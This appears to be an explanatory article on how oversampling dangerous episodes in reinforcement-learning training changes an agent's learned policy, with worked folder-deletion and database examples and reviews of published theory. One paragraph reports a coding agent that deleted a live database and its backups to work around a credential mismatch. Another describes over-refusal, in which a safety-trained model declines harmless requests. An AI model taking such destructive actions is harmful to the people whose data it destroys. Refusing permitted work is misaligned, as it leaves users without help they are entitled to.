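# When oversampling dangerous situations changes a reinforcement-learning policy

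## What oversampling danger means, and three ways of doing it

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to do more of whatever earned reward. Training runs over many episodes, each one attempt at a task from start to finish. Some episodes contain a danger that is rare in real use, such as ice on a road or a command that would wipe someone's only copy of their data. Developers often give the agent far more of these episodes than it will ever meet in real use, a practice called oversampling or enrichment. Anyone predicting what the trained agent will do needs to know which of its actions will change if the share of dangerous episodes goes up.

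In the simplest case, oversampling dangerous situations changes only the actions an agent takes when it cannot tell whether danger is present. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows this for training schemes that pick the environments an agent practises in. Its example is a self-driving car that practises on icy roads much more often than it will drive on them. If the car can tell from what it has seen and done so far whether the road is icy, the extra practice makes learning faster and more reliable without changing the best way of driving. Ice is usually hard to spot in advance, though, and when the car can't tell, the best way of driving can shift, so that the car drives very slowly even in fair weather.

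That answer depends on three conditions that real training can break. First, training and use must contain the same kinds of situation, a requirement Jiang and colleagues state outright. An agent that never encountered ice in training can handle it badly however visible it is. Second, the enrichment must not change the consequences of each action. If a developer makes a skid more likely on every patch of ice, fast driving becomes worse in training than in use, and even a car with perfect sight will learn to avoid it. Third, the agent's neural network must be able to treat a dangerous situation and a harmless one separately. All situations share the network's parameters, so what it learns from one can change how it responds to another.

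### The folder

Suppose an agent tidies a company's file server. A user asks it to delete a folder that may hold the only copy of some data. The agent can delete the folder or leave it.

| | Folder is redundant | Folder is the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for deleting | +1 | −20 |
| Reward for leaving | 0 | 0 |
| Share of cases in deployment | 99% | 1% |
| Share of cases in training | 50% | 50% |

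*Deployment* means the conditions in which the trained agent works, and the *training mix* is the proportion of each kind of situation in training. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which in this task is mainly whether a second copy of the folder exists. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives: the user's message, the folder's name and the list of files. In one version of the task, the observation also includes a flag reading "no backup exists" exactly when the folder is the only copy. The other version has no flag, so the two kinds of folder look alike to the agent.

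The *history* is all the observations and actions so far in an episode. If the agent opened a backup log two steps ago, what it found there is part of its history even though the log is no longer on the screen. A *policy* is the rule that turns a history or an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. "Delete unless the flag is up" and "delete nine times in ten" are both policies.

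The *action value* q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the folder task the episode ends with the choice, so the action value is the reward in the table. For example, q(redundant, delete) is +1 and q(only copy, delete) is −20. In a longer task it would also include later rewards, such as any penalty for the hours the agent spends rebuilding the data.

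With the flag, the agent can tell safe requests from dangerous ones. When the request is safe, it compares +1 with 0 and should delete; when it is dangerous, it compares −20 with 0 and should leave the folder alone. The 50% training rate doesn't affect either choice. Without the flag, the observation is *ambiguous*, meaning that it can occur both with and without danger, so the agent has to act on the average. At the deployment rate, deleting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.79, so the best policy is to delete. At the training rate, it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−20) = −9.5, so the best policy is to leave every folder alone. An agent that learns this second policy earns 0 per request in deployment instead of 0.79. The error comes from the *base rate* in training, which is how often danger is present before considering any evidence from the case at hand.

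OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model, gives "clean the folder" as an example of an innocent-sounding instruction that can involve permanently deleting files. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent deleted a storage volume to get around a credential mismatch, assuming the volume belonged to a test environment. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. In the terms above, the volume's contents were part of the state but missing from the agent's observation, and the agent acted without checking them.

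How realistic the 1% is depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. The paper counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions, so the figure supports little more than the order of magnitude.

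### Why developers enrich

When only copies appear in 1% of practice episodes, ten thousand episodes contain about a hundred of them, and the agent learns the consequences of deleting one only in the episodes where it does so. At 50%, ten thousand episodes contain about five thousand.

Estimates from few examples are also noisy. Suppose an agent without the flag practises at the deployment rate, where deleting is worth 0.79 on average. After a hundred deletions, there is a 37% chance that it has never deleted an only copy and so still estimates the value of deleting at +1. A single only copy among its first twenty deletions lowers the estimate to −0.05, and the agent would for a while prefer to leave folders alone. Both errors eventually disappear, but that can take a long time.

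Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied hazards that occur regardless of the agent's actions, such as a broken link in a computer network or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They call an event rare only if it is infrequent and has a large effect on the value of some state. If the hazard occurs with probability ε at each step, N steps yield about εN observations of it, and in their analysis the error from the ordinary steps is negligible compared with the error from those few observations. Conventional algorithms that sample such events at their natural rate are therefore likely to converge slowly, with estimates that vary considerably between runs.

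Jiang and colleagues point out that a car trained with ice only as often as it really occurs may do well on average and still fail to drive safely on ice. A developer who worries about those rare conditions therefore also has good reason to make ice more common in training than it is on the road.

### Three ways of enriching

The developer can distort it in three places, and the place matters for what the agent learns.

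The most direct way is to choose which episodes start. The simulator sets up an only-copy folder in every second episode, which changes only the base rate. Everything after that runs as it would in deployment, so deleting an only copy still gives a reward of −20 and deleting a redundant folder still gives +1. Sometimes an algorithm chooses the episodes. Prioritized Level Replay, the method on which Jiang and colleagues build, stores training environments from which the agent seems to have most left to learn, and with a set probability draws the next episode from that store. Icy roads can accumulate there because the car drives badly on them, even if nobody decided to oversample ice.

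A developer can instead let episodes come in their natural proportions and change how much each one counts. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, and each piece of recorded experience contributes to it. If only copies make up 1% of episodes, replaying each only-copy episode 99 times, or multiplying its contribution by 99, gives the two kinds of folder equal weight, much as a 50:50 mix would. But this adds no information, because a hundred recorded only copies are still the same hundred folders after 99 replays, with whatever oddities they happened to have.

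This kind of re-weighting can make an action look worse than it is. If the same action in the same state can end well or badly by chance, selecting records because they ended badly overrepresents the bad outcomes. Selecting records by what the agent could observe when it acted avoids this problem.

The third way is to raise the chance that a hazard strikes during an episode. In the folder task, a backup server could sometimes fail after the agent checks it but before the agent deletes the folder. A higher failure rate makes deletion riskier, so it can change the best action even for an agent that has all the information available at the time.

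Frank and colleagues enrich in this way and then correct for the distortion. They assume that the simulator has one adjustable setting, the probability of the rare event, and that the true probability is known. Each time the agent learns from a step, the algorithm multiplies the newly sampled value by the ratio of the outcome's true probability to its simulated probability. This technique, called importance sampling, restores the true value on average. If the simulator raises a hazard from 1% to 50%, a step on which the hazard occurs gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a step on which it does not occur gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

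Such weights can themselves add noise, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the simulated rate, with the goal of sampling the hazard in proportion to its contribution to the value. Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge, both with a separate entry for every state and with a linear approximation. The method did well against the standard one on randomly generated problems and on a large network-planning task. The method estimates how good a given policy is, which is only part of finding a better one.

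OpenAI put a hazard inside the episode without describing any such correction. Its coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. So during the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned reward if it did not revert them. This training teaches the agent what to do once an edit is in the files, where the agent can see it. The frequency of edits matters more for what the agent does beforehand, such as whether it starts a long operation that an edit could spoil. OpenAI does not report how often edits occur in training or in ordinary use, so the degree of oversampling is unknown.

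### The recipe for Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about proportions. Beam is a language model for coding, reasoning and agentic work that the startup Reflection AI unveiled on 5 October 2026. It is the company's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters.

Reflection trained two models from the same starting point, one specialised in coding, reasoning and tool use, and the other, called the alignment teacher, in safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The released model then learned from both through distillation. It generated its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards those of whichever teacher suited the task.

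Beam's training oversamples dangerous situations in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, by choosing which episodes start. Safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of that teacher's mix, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Harmful tasks are therefore about 4.2% of the mix and harmless safety tasks about 0.8%. These percentages don't apply to Beam's training as a whole, because the coding teacher had its own high-compute run.

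"Harmful" here mostly means a request that the model should refuse, rather than a hazard hidden in a folder. Most of the safety tasks are single requests. The rest include longer conversations, disguised harmful requests, and tool-use tasks with planted instructions or an available dangerous action. An AI judge passes a response if it answers a harmless request, or refuses or redirects a harmful one. Reflection also dropped the tasks that the model handled reliably before reinforcement learning, so the mix leans towards hard cases as well as harmful ones.

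Whether 4.2% or five in six is the proportion that matters depends on what the model can tell apart. A request for a pasta recipe resembles nothing in the safety tasks, so the ratio of harmful to harmless tasks among them should hardly affect how the model responds. A question about mixing cleaning products could be harmful or harmless, and the alignment teacher probably encountered many more harmful than harmless requests of that sort. The risk is over-refusal, in which the model declines or stops a harmless task because it resembles a harmful one. Reflection included the harmless tasks to reduce that risk.

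They did not prevent over-refusal entirely. During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Reflection saw the same pattern across its training iterations, with a shift towards refusal followed by a partial reversal. On the company's own conversational test, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A danger-heavy mix would reduce harmless compliance on ambiguous requests, but so would a judge that leans towards refusal. These figures cannot separate the two explanations because they compare stages of one recipe, not different mixes.

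## Why frequency drops out when the agent can see the danger

The folder agent with the flag deletes a folder with probability y when the flag is down and x when it is up. At the deployment rate, its average reward per request is 0.99 × y × 1 + 0.01 × x × (−20), or 0.99y − 0.2x. At the training rate, it is 0.5y − 10x. Almost every policy scores differently under the two formulas, but both are largest at y = 1 and x = 0 because reward rises with y and falls with x. Raising the share of folders that are only copies from 1% to 50% changes the size of each coefficient but not its sign.

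The argument works for any number of states and actions. Write d(s) for the weight of state s, meaning the share of training that takes place there, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If each episode is a single choice, the average reward is

J(π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) q(s,a)

The inner sum for a state contains only that state's own action probabilities. An agent that can set those probabilities separately in each state therefore maximises J by maximising each inner sum on its own, which means always taking the action with the highest q(s,a). The weight d(s) multiplies every action's term in that state by the same positive number, so it cannot change which term is largest. (If two actions tie, either is optimal, and the training mix may influence which one the agent settles on, at no cost in reward.)

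In longer tasks, q(s,a) depends on what the agent does later, and the agent's own actions affect how often it reaches each state. Frequency still drops out, which can be shown by working backwards from the end. At the last step, q(s,a) is just the reward, so the best action depends only on rewards. One step earlier, q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that can come next, where the best actions are already known. Repeating this back to the start gives the best action in every state without using the share of episodes that begin in each one. The same policy is therefore best from every starting state, a theorem that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits to Bellman and Dreyfus. The theorem also covers tasks with no fixed last step, as long as later rewards count for progressively less.

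A policy that is best from every state earns the highest average reward no matter how often a developer starts training in each one. If every state is sometimes used as a start, any policy with the highest possible average must also be best from every state, because a shortfall in one state lowers the average and no other state can make up for it. If training never starts in a state, and the best policy never reaches it from elsewhere, the agent can do anything there without losing training reward.

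The proof relies on four conditions:

- The agent can tell the states apart. Without the flag, x and y are the same number, and its best value depends on the mix.
- Each state has its own entry, as in a table, where an update in one state leaves all the others untouched. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a post on work by Kumar, Gupta and Levine, draws the same line: outside tables, the action values that an agent learns depend on the mix of data in training.
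- Rewards and transitions are the same in training and deployment, which rules out making a hazard more likely to strike mid-episode.
- Training includes every state that the agent will face in deployment.

### What the share does change

The proof describes the best policy, and training has to find it by small steps. A tabular softmax policy stores one number θ(s,a) for each action in each state and takes actions with probabilities proportional to exp θ(s,a). Policy-gradient training moves each number in proportion to its effect on the average reward:

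change in θ(s,a) = η d(s) π(a|s) (q(s,a) − v(s))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and v(s) is the value of the state, the average of q(s,a) over the actions the policy currently takes there. An action whose q(s,a) is above this average gains probability.

Suppose the flag is up and the agent deletes half the time. Then v(s) is −10, and deleting is worth 10 less than that. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the push on deleting is d(s) × 0.5 × (−10), which is −0.05 when 1% of cases are only copies and −2.5 when 50% are. The second push is fifty times larger but has the same direction, because the direction comes from q(s,a) − v(s), which does not contain d(s).

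The shares add up to one, though, so putting more weight on folders that are the only copy leaves less for redundant folders. The table below shows the results of applying the update rule, starting from even odds in both states, with a learning rate of 0.01 and exact action values.

| Only copies in training | Updates until the agent deletes under 1% of only copies | Updates until it deletes over 99% of redundant folders |
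|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27,000 | 5,500 |
| 5% | 5,400 | 5,700 |
| 50% | 540 | 10,800 |

All three agents are converging on the same policy. The agent trained with 1% only copies is slow to learn to leave them alone, and the agent trained with 50% is slow to learn to delete redundant folders. With these rewards, a share near 5% teaches both behaviors fastest. A mistake on an only copy loses twenty times as much reward as a mistake on a redundant folder, so it also produces an update twenty times as strong, and about one only copy for every twenty redundant folders balances the two. A developer who must estimate the values from noisy episodes may still want more than 5%, but there is no particular reason to choose equal shares.

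### How much weight a state needs

In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) worked out how much weight each state needs for this kind of training to succeed. They let the weights change arbitrarily between updates, whether or not they match how often the current policy visits each state. They prove that the values converge to the best possible ones if and only if, in every state, the sum of learning rate times weight over all updates is infinite.

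At a constant learning rate, a constant share of 1% or 50% meets the condition, because adding a fixed positive number forever eventually passes any limit. If the share halves after every update, the total stays finite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Unlimited total weight is enough for every state's value to reach the best possible. Every update moves probability towards actions that beat the state's current average, so the value of each state never falls. It also cannot exceed the best possible value, so it settles at a limit. If that limit were below the best, some state would have an action with a lasting advantage over what the agent earns there, and each update would shift probability towards the better actions by at least a fixed multiple of that update's weight. With unlimited total weight, these shifts would add up to infinity, which is impossible because a probability cannot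 rise above 1.

That argument applies to a table that stores the probabilities directly. The softmax version takes more work to prove because the gradient for an action is proportional to the action's current probability, so it can nearly vanish for a good action that the agent rarely takes. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had to rule out the policy settling permanently on actions that are only as good as its current average.

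They show the condition is necessary using an example with one state and two actions, one of which has a slightly lower reward. If the total weight is finite, the stored numbers can move only a finite distance, so a softmax policy keeps taking the worse action with some fixed probability. In the folder task, if a developer removed sole copies from training after a while, a tabular agent would keep a small, permanent chance of deleting one.

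The theorem assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are known, so every update uses exact action values. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate those values, and the estimates become exact only if it also tries every action in every state infinitely often. Laroche and Tachet des Combes expect convergence with this added condition, but they did not formally prove it. Oversampling leaves the best policy unchanged in either case, because that result concerns the objective and holds for any training method.

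The theorem also bounds the speed of learning. If each state has a single best action, then after enough training (the theorem does not specify how much), the remaining shortfall is at most a constant divided by the smallest product of accumulated weight and action gap among the states the best policy visits. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, which is 20 for an only copy and 1 for a redundant folder. When only copies have a 1% share, each update adds 0.2 to their product and 0.99 to the product for redundant folders, in units of the learning rate, so the only copies limit the speed. At 50%, each update adds 10 and 0.5, so the redundant folders limit it. The smaller product rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, matching the ratio of 27,000 to 10,800 in the table.

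The weights matter most when the agent's own behaviour sets them. Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested a chain of states in which the agent can stop at any point for a small reward or continue without reward to a larger one at the end. Ordinary training weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. This weighting failed on a 15-state chain even when stopping at once was worth only a tenth of the full walk, because the agent learned to stop early and then rarely updated the later states. When half of the weight was spread evenly over all states, training quickly solved a 25-state chain in which stopping was worth 95% of the full walk. These runs used exact values, so noisy estimates did not cause the failure.

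An agent that learns early on to turn down file-server work is in the same position, because it rarely reaches the states where it could learn to do that work safely. Starting some episodes in those states keeps their weight from fading. But on randomly generated problems, where any policy has some chance of reaching every state, weighting all states evenly slowed training, and a mixture of even and ordinary weights did best.

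### Coverage and guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues proved that ordinary policy-gradient training of a softmax table reaches the best policy if every state has a positive chance of starting an episode and the learning rate is small enough. They left open whether training could do so without that coverage, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes later showed that in general it cannot.

The proof by Agarwal and colleagues does not show how fast plain softmax training converges. For a version with an added penalty on very small action probabilities, they bound the number of updates needed to come within a given distance of the best reward. The bound grows with the square of the distribution mismatch coefficient. This coefficient is the largest value, over all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state during use divided by the share of training episodes that start there.

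In the folder task, a 1% share of only copies in training matches deployment, so the coefficient for average deployment performance is 1. With a 50% share, redundant folders make up 99% of use but only half of the training starts, so the coefficient is 1.98. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient, so it is about four times worse with the 50% mix. For performance on only copies alone, the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100 with the 1% mix and 1/0.5 = 2 with the 50% mix, which makes the bound 2,500 times worse with the 1% mix. Enrichment therefore gives a much stronger guarantee about the dangerous cases and a modestly weaker one about the average case. Both bounds are worst-case limits, and actual training can be far quicker than either.

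Some algorithms remove even the effect of a state's frequency on learning speed. Natural policy gradient rescales each update by a measure of how sensitive the policy's behaviour is to its parameters. In a softmax table, a rare state has a weak gradient and a correspondingly small sensitivity, so dividing one by the other cancels the state's frequency. In a one-step task, the method multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate and the advantage is q(s,a) − v(s), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With the flag up and a learning rate of 0.1, one update cuts the probability of deleting from 50% to 12%, whether 1% or 50% of the mix consists of only copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on the number of updates that depends on neither the number of states nor the mismatch coefficient.

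This again assumes exact advantages. An agent that has to estimate them still sees few only copies at the 1% share.

### When training holds the policy near a reference

Language-model training often adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The best policy is then no longer a single best action in each state. The state's frequency still cancels, as long as the penalty and the reward use the same weights. The contribution of state s to the objective is

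d(s) [ Σ_a π(a|s) q(s,a) − β Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the two become more different. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Because d(s) is outside the bracket, it scales the reward and the penalty equally, so the best policy in state s is the one that maximises the bracket.

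To find it, move a little probability from one action to another. At the maximum, a tiny move of this kind must leave the bracket unchanged, so q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities in that state add up to 1. Nothing in the formula depends on how often the state occurs. In longer tasks, q(s,a) has to include later penalties as well as later rewards, and the backwards argument then goes through as before.

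Suppose the reference model deletes 90% of folders whatever the flag shows, and β is 5. The best policy then deletes 92% of redundant folders and 14% of only copies. Adding more only copies to the training mix will not lower the 14%, because the optimal rate is the same for any positive share of only copies. Doubling the penalty for deleting an only copy, from −20 to −40, would lower it to 0.3%. Reducing β would also lower it.

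The cancellation fails if the penalty and the reward weight the states differently. In the penalised version that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the reward follows the states that the agent visits while the penalty counts all states equally, and their bound on the advantage still left in a state depends on how often episodes start there. In the folder task, suppose the penalty weights the two states equally, β stays at 5, and the reward follows the training mix. When only copies make up 1% of the mix, the penalty outweighs the reward in the flagged state, and the best policy deletes 89% of them. When they make up 50%, it deletes 14%. The same could happen if a developer computes the penalty on a separate set of ordinary prompts.

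### From none to a few, and from a few to many

When training contains no only copies, d(s) is zero for the flagged state, so that state and its penalty drop out of the objective. Every action there is then equally good under the training objective, and a tabular agent keeps its initial policy there. In the example with a reference model, it continues to delete 90% of only copies. If only copies make up any positive share of training, even 0.1%, the optimum is to delete 14% of them, and raising the share from 0.1% to 50% doesn't change that optimum.

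When dangerous situations are rare, a training run may contain none. If one training episode in 10,000 contains an only copy, a run of 5,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing none. Chance also matters when outcomes vary. Suppose nobody needed half of the flagged folders, so deleting one earns +1 half the time and −41 the other half, which still averages −20. After three deletions, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them went well, in which case the agent would estimate the value of deleting at +1. After ten deletions, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

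Beyond that point, more examples make learning faster and more reliable, and in a short run the faster learning can look like a different policy. Without the reference penalty, and with the settings used for the table, an agent trained at the 1% share still deletes 2.9% of only copies after 10,000 updates, compared with 0.05% for one trained at 50%. Someone comparing the two then would conclude that enrichment had made the second agent more careful, but after 100,000 updates the first agent's rate is down to 0.26%.

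## When frequency matters even though the danger is visible

The proof that frequency doesn't matter assumes that each action's value is fixed. Making a hazard more likely to occur partway through an episode changes those values, so an agent that sees its current state perfectly can still learn the wrong action.

Suppose an agent must move a database by either a quick method or a slow one. The quick method earns 1, but if the network fails during the move, the database crashes in plain view and the agent loses 20. The slow method earns 0.5 whether or not the network fails. If the network fails with probability ε, the quick method earns 1 − 20ε on average, which is more than 0.5 as long as ε is below 2.5%. At a true rate of 1%, it earns 0.8 on average. If a developer raises the rate to 10% in training, the quick method's average falls to −1, and the agent learns the slow method. In deployment,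 that agent earns 0.5 per move instead of 0.8.

A warning flag can't help when chance settles the failure during the move, because the failure hasn't happened when the agent chooses. A better sensor can't help either, though it would help the folder agent. Jiang and colleagues identify inherent randomness in the environment as one way an agent's history can leave something undecided, so that the training mix matters. The agent faces the same choice if a hidden coin toss settled the failure before the episode began. In both cases it has to act on a probability that it learns from training.

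Once the database has crashed, the agent can see the crash, and the best repair doesn't depend on how often crashes happened in training, unless a second failure can occur during the repair. Raising the failure rate is therefore a safe way to teach recovery, but it can distort how much precaution the agent learns to take. A developer who wants to teach only recovery can start some episodes just after a crash without changing the failure rate.

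### Correcting for a raised hazard rate

Frank and colleagues describe such hazards with a mixture. The probability p of each possible next state is

p = (1 − ε) f + ε g

Here ε is the chance that the hazard strikes, f is the probability of that next state in normal operation, and g is its probability when the hazard strikes. All three can vary with the current state, but only f depends on the action. The reward may also depend on the action, so the action can still affect how much harm the hazard does. This is how the slow method gets through a network failure unharmed. The simulator replaces ε with a higher rate ε̂ and leaves f and g unchanged. The importance-sampling correction then multiplies each outcome by ε/ε̂ if the hazard struck and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not.

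For the database, the weights are 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 after a crash and 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 otherwise. The quick method's return is 1 if the network holds and 1 − 20 = −19 if it fails, so its weighted average is 0.1 × 0.1 × (−19) + 0.9 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.8. The slow method's average stays at 0.5, so the agent again chooses the quick method.

With the weights in place, the simulated rate affects only how noisy the estimate is. The last column below gives the variance of a single weighted episode, which is its average squared distance from the true value of 0.8.

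| Failure rate in training | Quick method's average, no weights | Quick method's average, with weights | Variance with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (true rate) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.96 |
| 10% | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 16% | −2.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −9.0 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 90% | −17.0 | 0.8 | 9.20 |

The number of episodes needed for a given precision grows with the variance, so training at 16% needs about a fifth as many as training at the true rate. Training at 90% needs more than twice as many as training at the true rate, because the agent sees so few successful moves that each one has to be weighted by 9.9.

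The 16% comes from Frank and colleagues' sampling rule. They split a state's value into T, the part that comes through the hazard, and U, the rest, and sample the hazard at the rate |T|/(|T| + |U|). For the quick method, T is 0.01 × (−19) = −0.19 and U is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the rate is 0.19/1.18, or 16%. T and U aren't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a rate of 50%, estimates both as it runs, and keeps the rate slightly away from 0 and 1.

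Their first test used randomly generated problems with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 per step. They gave the standard method 2,300 real steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event at least once in each batch. The standard method still did worse. The new method nearly matched an older algorithm that requires knowing, and being able to change, every transition probability in the simulator.

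The second test was a telecommunications network linking ten cities in a tree, where any broken link cuts off traffic. Each link fails about once in four years. The algorithm settled on a daily probability of 0.155 for a failure somewhere in the network, which means each link fails about every 54 days. Frank and colleagues give the true daily probability as 0.00896, although nine links that each fail with probability 1/1460 would give about 0.006. The algorithm therefore oversampled failures by a factor of about 17 using the first figure, or 25 using the second. It reached a stable estimate quickly, while the standard method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

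### Learning a policy with corrected hazards

Both tests measured how good a fixed policy is. Frank's 2009 master's thesis also used the method to learn a policy for building the ten-city network, where it did about as well as the standard algorithm. The agent first learned to build very large networks and then to prune them. A broken link loses no traffic in a network with many spare routes, so for most of training there was no harmful rare event to oversample. The benefit of oversampling a hazard therefore depends on the policies the agent tries during training.

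In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found a clear benefit from combining the same weights and sampling rule with Q-learning, which improves the policy while estimating action values. Their agent decides which nearby server runs a user's service as the user moves, and whether to pay for a backup on a second server. The chosen server has a 1% chance of failing in each time slot. In an experiment with nine locations, the learned value of one state was about −15 with a backup on another server, −75 with no backup, and −81 with the backup on the same server as the service, where one failure would disable both.

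The researchers tested every trained policy at the true failure rate. The agent trained with oversampling and weights had a lower average cost than one trained at the true rate, and a much lower cost when servers failed. Its costs for storing and moving backups were higher in ordinary times.

So enrichment produced a more cautious agent even though the weights had removed the distortion. In the experiment with three locations, a failure without a backup cost 4,000, which at 1% is an average loss of 40 per time slot, while delays cost between 2 and 10. A backup was probably the right choice at the true rate, and the agent trained at that rate had not learned to make it. Siew and colleagues report that the comparison agents there had learned little better than random policies. The gap between the agents reflects how well each one learned. (The experiments are firmer evidence than the paper's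 proof that the estimates stay bounded, which averages over the raised probabilities at a step where the weights call for the true ones.)

Neither group trained an agent at a raised rate without weights, so the over-caution in the database example is a calculated result that they did not test.

Other methods choose the hazards while the policy is still changing. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) fits a statistical model of how reward depends on both the policy and the simulator's settings, then uses it to pick the next policy and setting to try. The stated reason is that random sampling can require too many trials to be practical and still miss rare events that matter. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) adjust the policy and the distribution of settings together. They prove that their method reaches a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small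 change improves, and report that it learned better and faster than an ordinary policy-gradient method.

These corrections depend on the developer having an accurate estimate of the true rate. If the developer believes the network fails 3% of the time when it really fails 1% of the time, the weighted value of the quick method comes out at 0.4, and the agent still learns the slow method. Frank and colleagues expect that learning the true rate from data would be difficult in practice.

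Long tasks bring a second difficulty, because an algorithm that scores whole episodes has to multiply together the weights from every step. If the network can fail at any of 100 steps, an episode without a failure gets a weight of 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. Methods that learn one step at a time can apply a single weight per update, but Frank and colleagues' version for large state spaces carries a running product of weights, which they say can make learning very noisy. They can drop one of the multiplications if ordinary and hazardous states share no features.

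### A harm budget shared across situations

Frequency can also matter even when the hazard rates are exactly right, if the developer caps average harm. The agent then maximizes its reward while keeping its average rate of harm under a limit. This problem is usually called a constrained Markov decision process, where a Markov decision process is a task described by states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

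Suppose an agent can accept or decline two kinds of job and can always tell which kind it has. Accepting a job earns a reward of 1, but causes harm in 10% of risky jobs and 2% of routine ones. Harm may occur in at most 2.5% of all jobs offered. If 5% of the jobs are risky, the agent can accept everything, because the average harm is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. If half are risky, accepting everything would cause harm in 6% of jobs. The agent should then accept every routine job, since these earn the same reward for a fifth of the harm. Routine jobs would cause harm in 1% of all jobs offered, leaving 1.5% for risky ones. The agent can therefore accept only 30% of risky jobs, since 0.5 × 0.3 × 10% = 1.5%.

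To see where the earlier proof fails, let d be the share of risky jobs, x the probability of accepting a risky job and y the probability of accepting a routine one. The standard technique charges the agent a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of harm, and maximises

d x (1 − 0.1λ) + (1 − d) y (1 − 0.02λ) + 0.025λ

For a fixed λ, the best policy again doesn't depend on the mix of jobs. The agent should accept risky jobs if λ is below 10 and routine jobs if λ is below 50. But training has to find the lowest λ at which the agent keeps to the budget, and that value depends on d. When risky jobs make up 5% of the mix, the budget doesn't bind, so λ is 0. With equal shares, λ rises to 10. The agent then neither gains nor loses by accepting a risky job, and the budget alone determines the 30%.

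The harm budget limits the policy only when risky jobs exceed 6.25% of the mix. Above that share, the best acceptance rate for risky jobs is 0.2 + 0.05/d, where d is their share of the mix. This rate is 70% at a 10% share and 45% at a 20% share, and it never falls below 25%. An agent trained on equal shares but used where 5% of jobs are risky causes harm in only 2.05% of cases, leaving part of its budget unused. An agent trained with 5% risky jobs but used where they make up 20% still accepts everything and exceeds its budget, causing harm in 3.6% of cases.

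The shared weight on harm can also affect the routine jobs. Suppose the developer adds the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, with a strength β of 0.5 and a reference that accepts half of all jobs. When 5% of jobs are risky, the best policy accepts 88% of both kinds. When half are risky, it accepts 34% of risky jobs and 81% of routine ones. The routine jobs are no more dangerous than before, but the small amount of harm they cause now counts more heavily against accepting them.

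A developer can avoid this by fixing the penalty for harm in advance, since the mix then has no influence on it. They can also keep the budget and weight each case by its share in deployment divided by its share in training. In the example, the weights are 0.1 for risky jobs and 1.9 for routine ones, which brings the measured harm of accepting everything back to 2.4%. A separate cap for each kind of job would also work, although it is a different rule. With a cap of 2.5% per kind, the agent would accept a quarter of risky jobs in any mix.

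These results are calculations for an invented task. They hold for any training method that finds the best policy within the harm budget, but they don't show how much oversampling would change the policy in a real training run with such a budget.

### Stopping early, and steps that link a whole batch

A training run may stop before reaching the best policy, even when that policy is the same for every mix. The table shows the agents after 2,000 updates in the folder task with the flag, using the same settings as earlier (a learning rate of 0.01, exact values and even odds at the start).

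| Only copies in training | Redundant folders deleted | Only copies deleted | Average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 17% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.3% | 0.93 |

Both agents earn about the same average reward in deployment, so comparing only their rewards would not reveal that one of them deletes an irreplaceable folder about one time in six.

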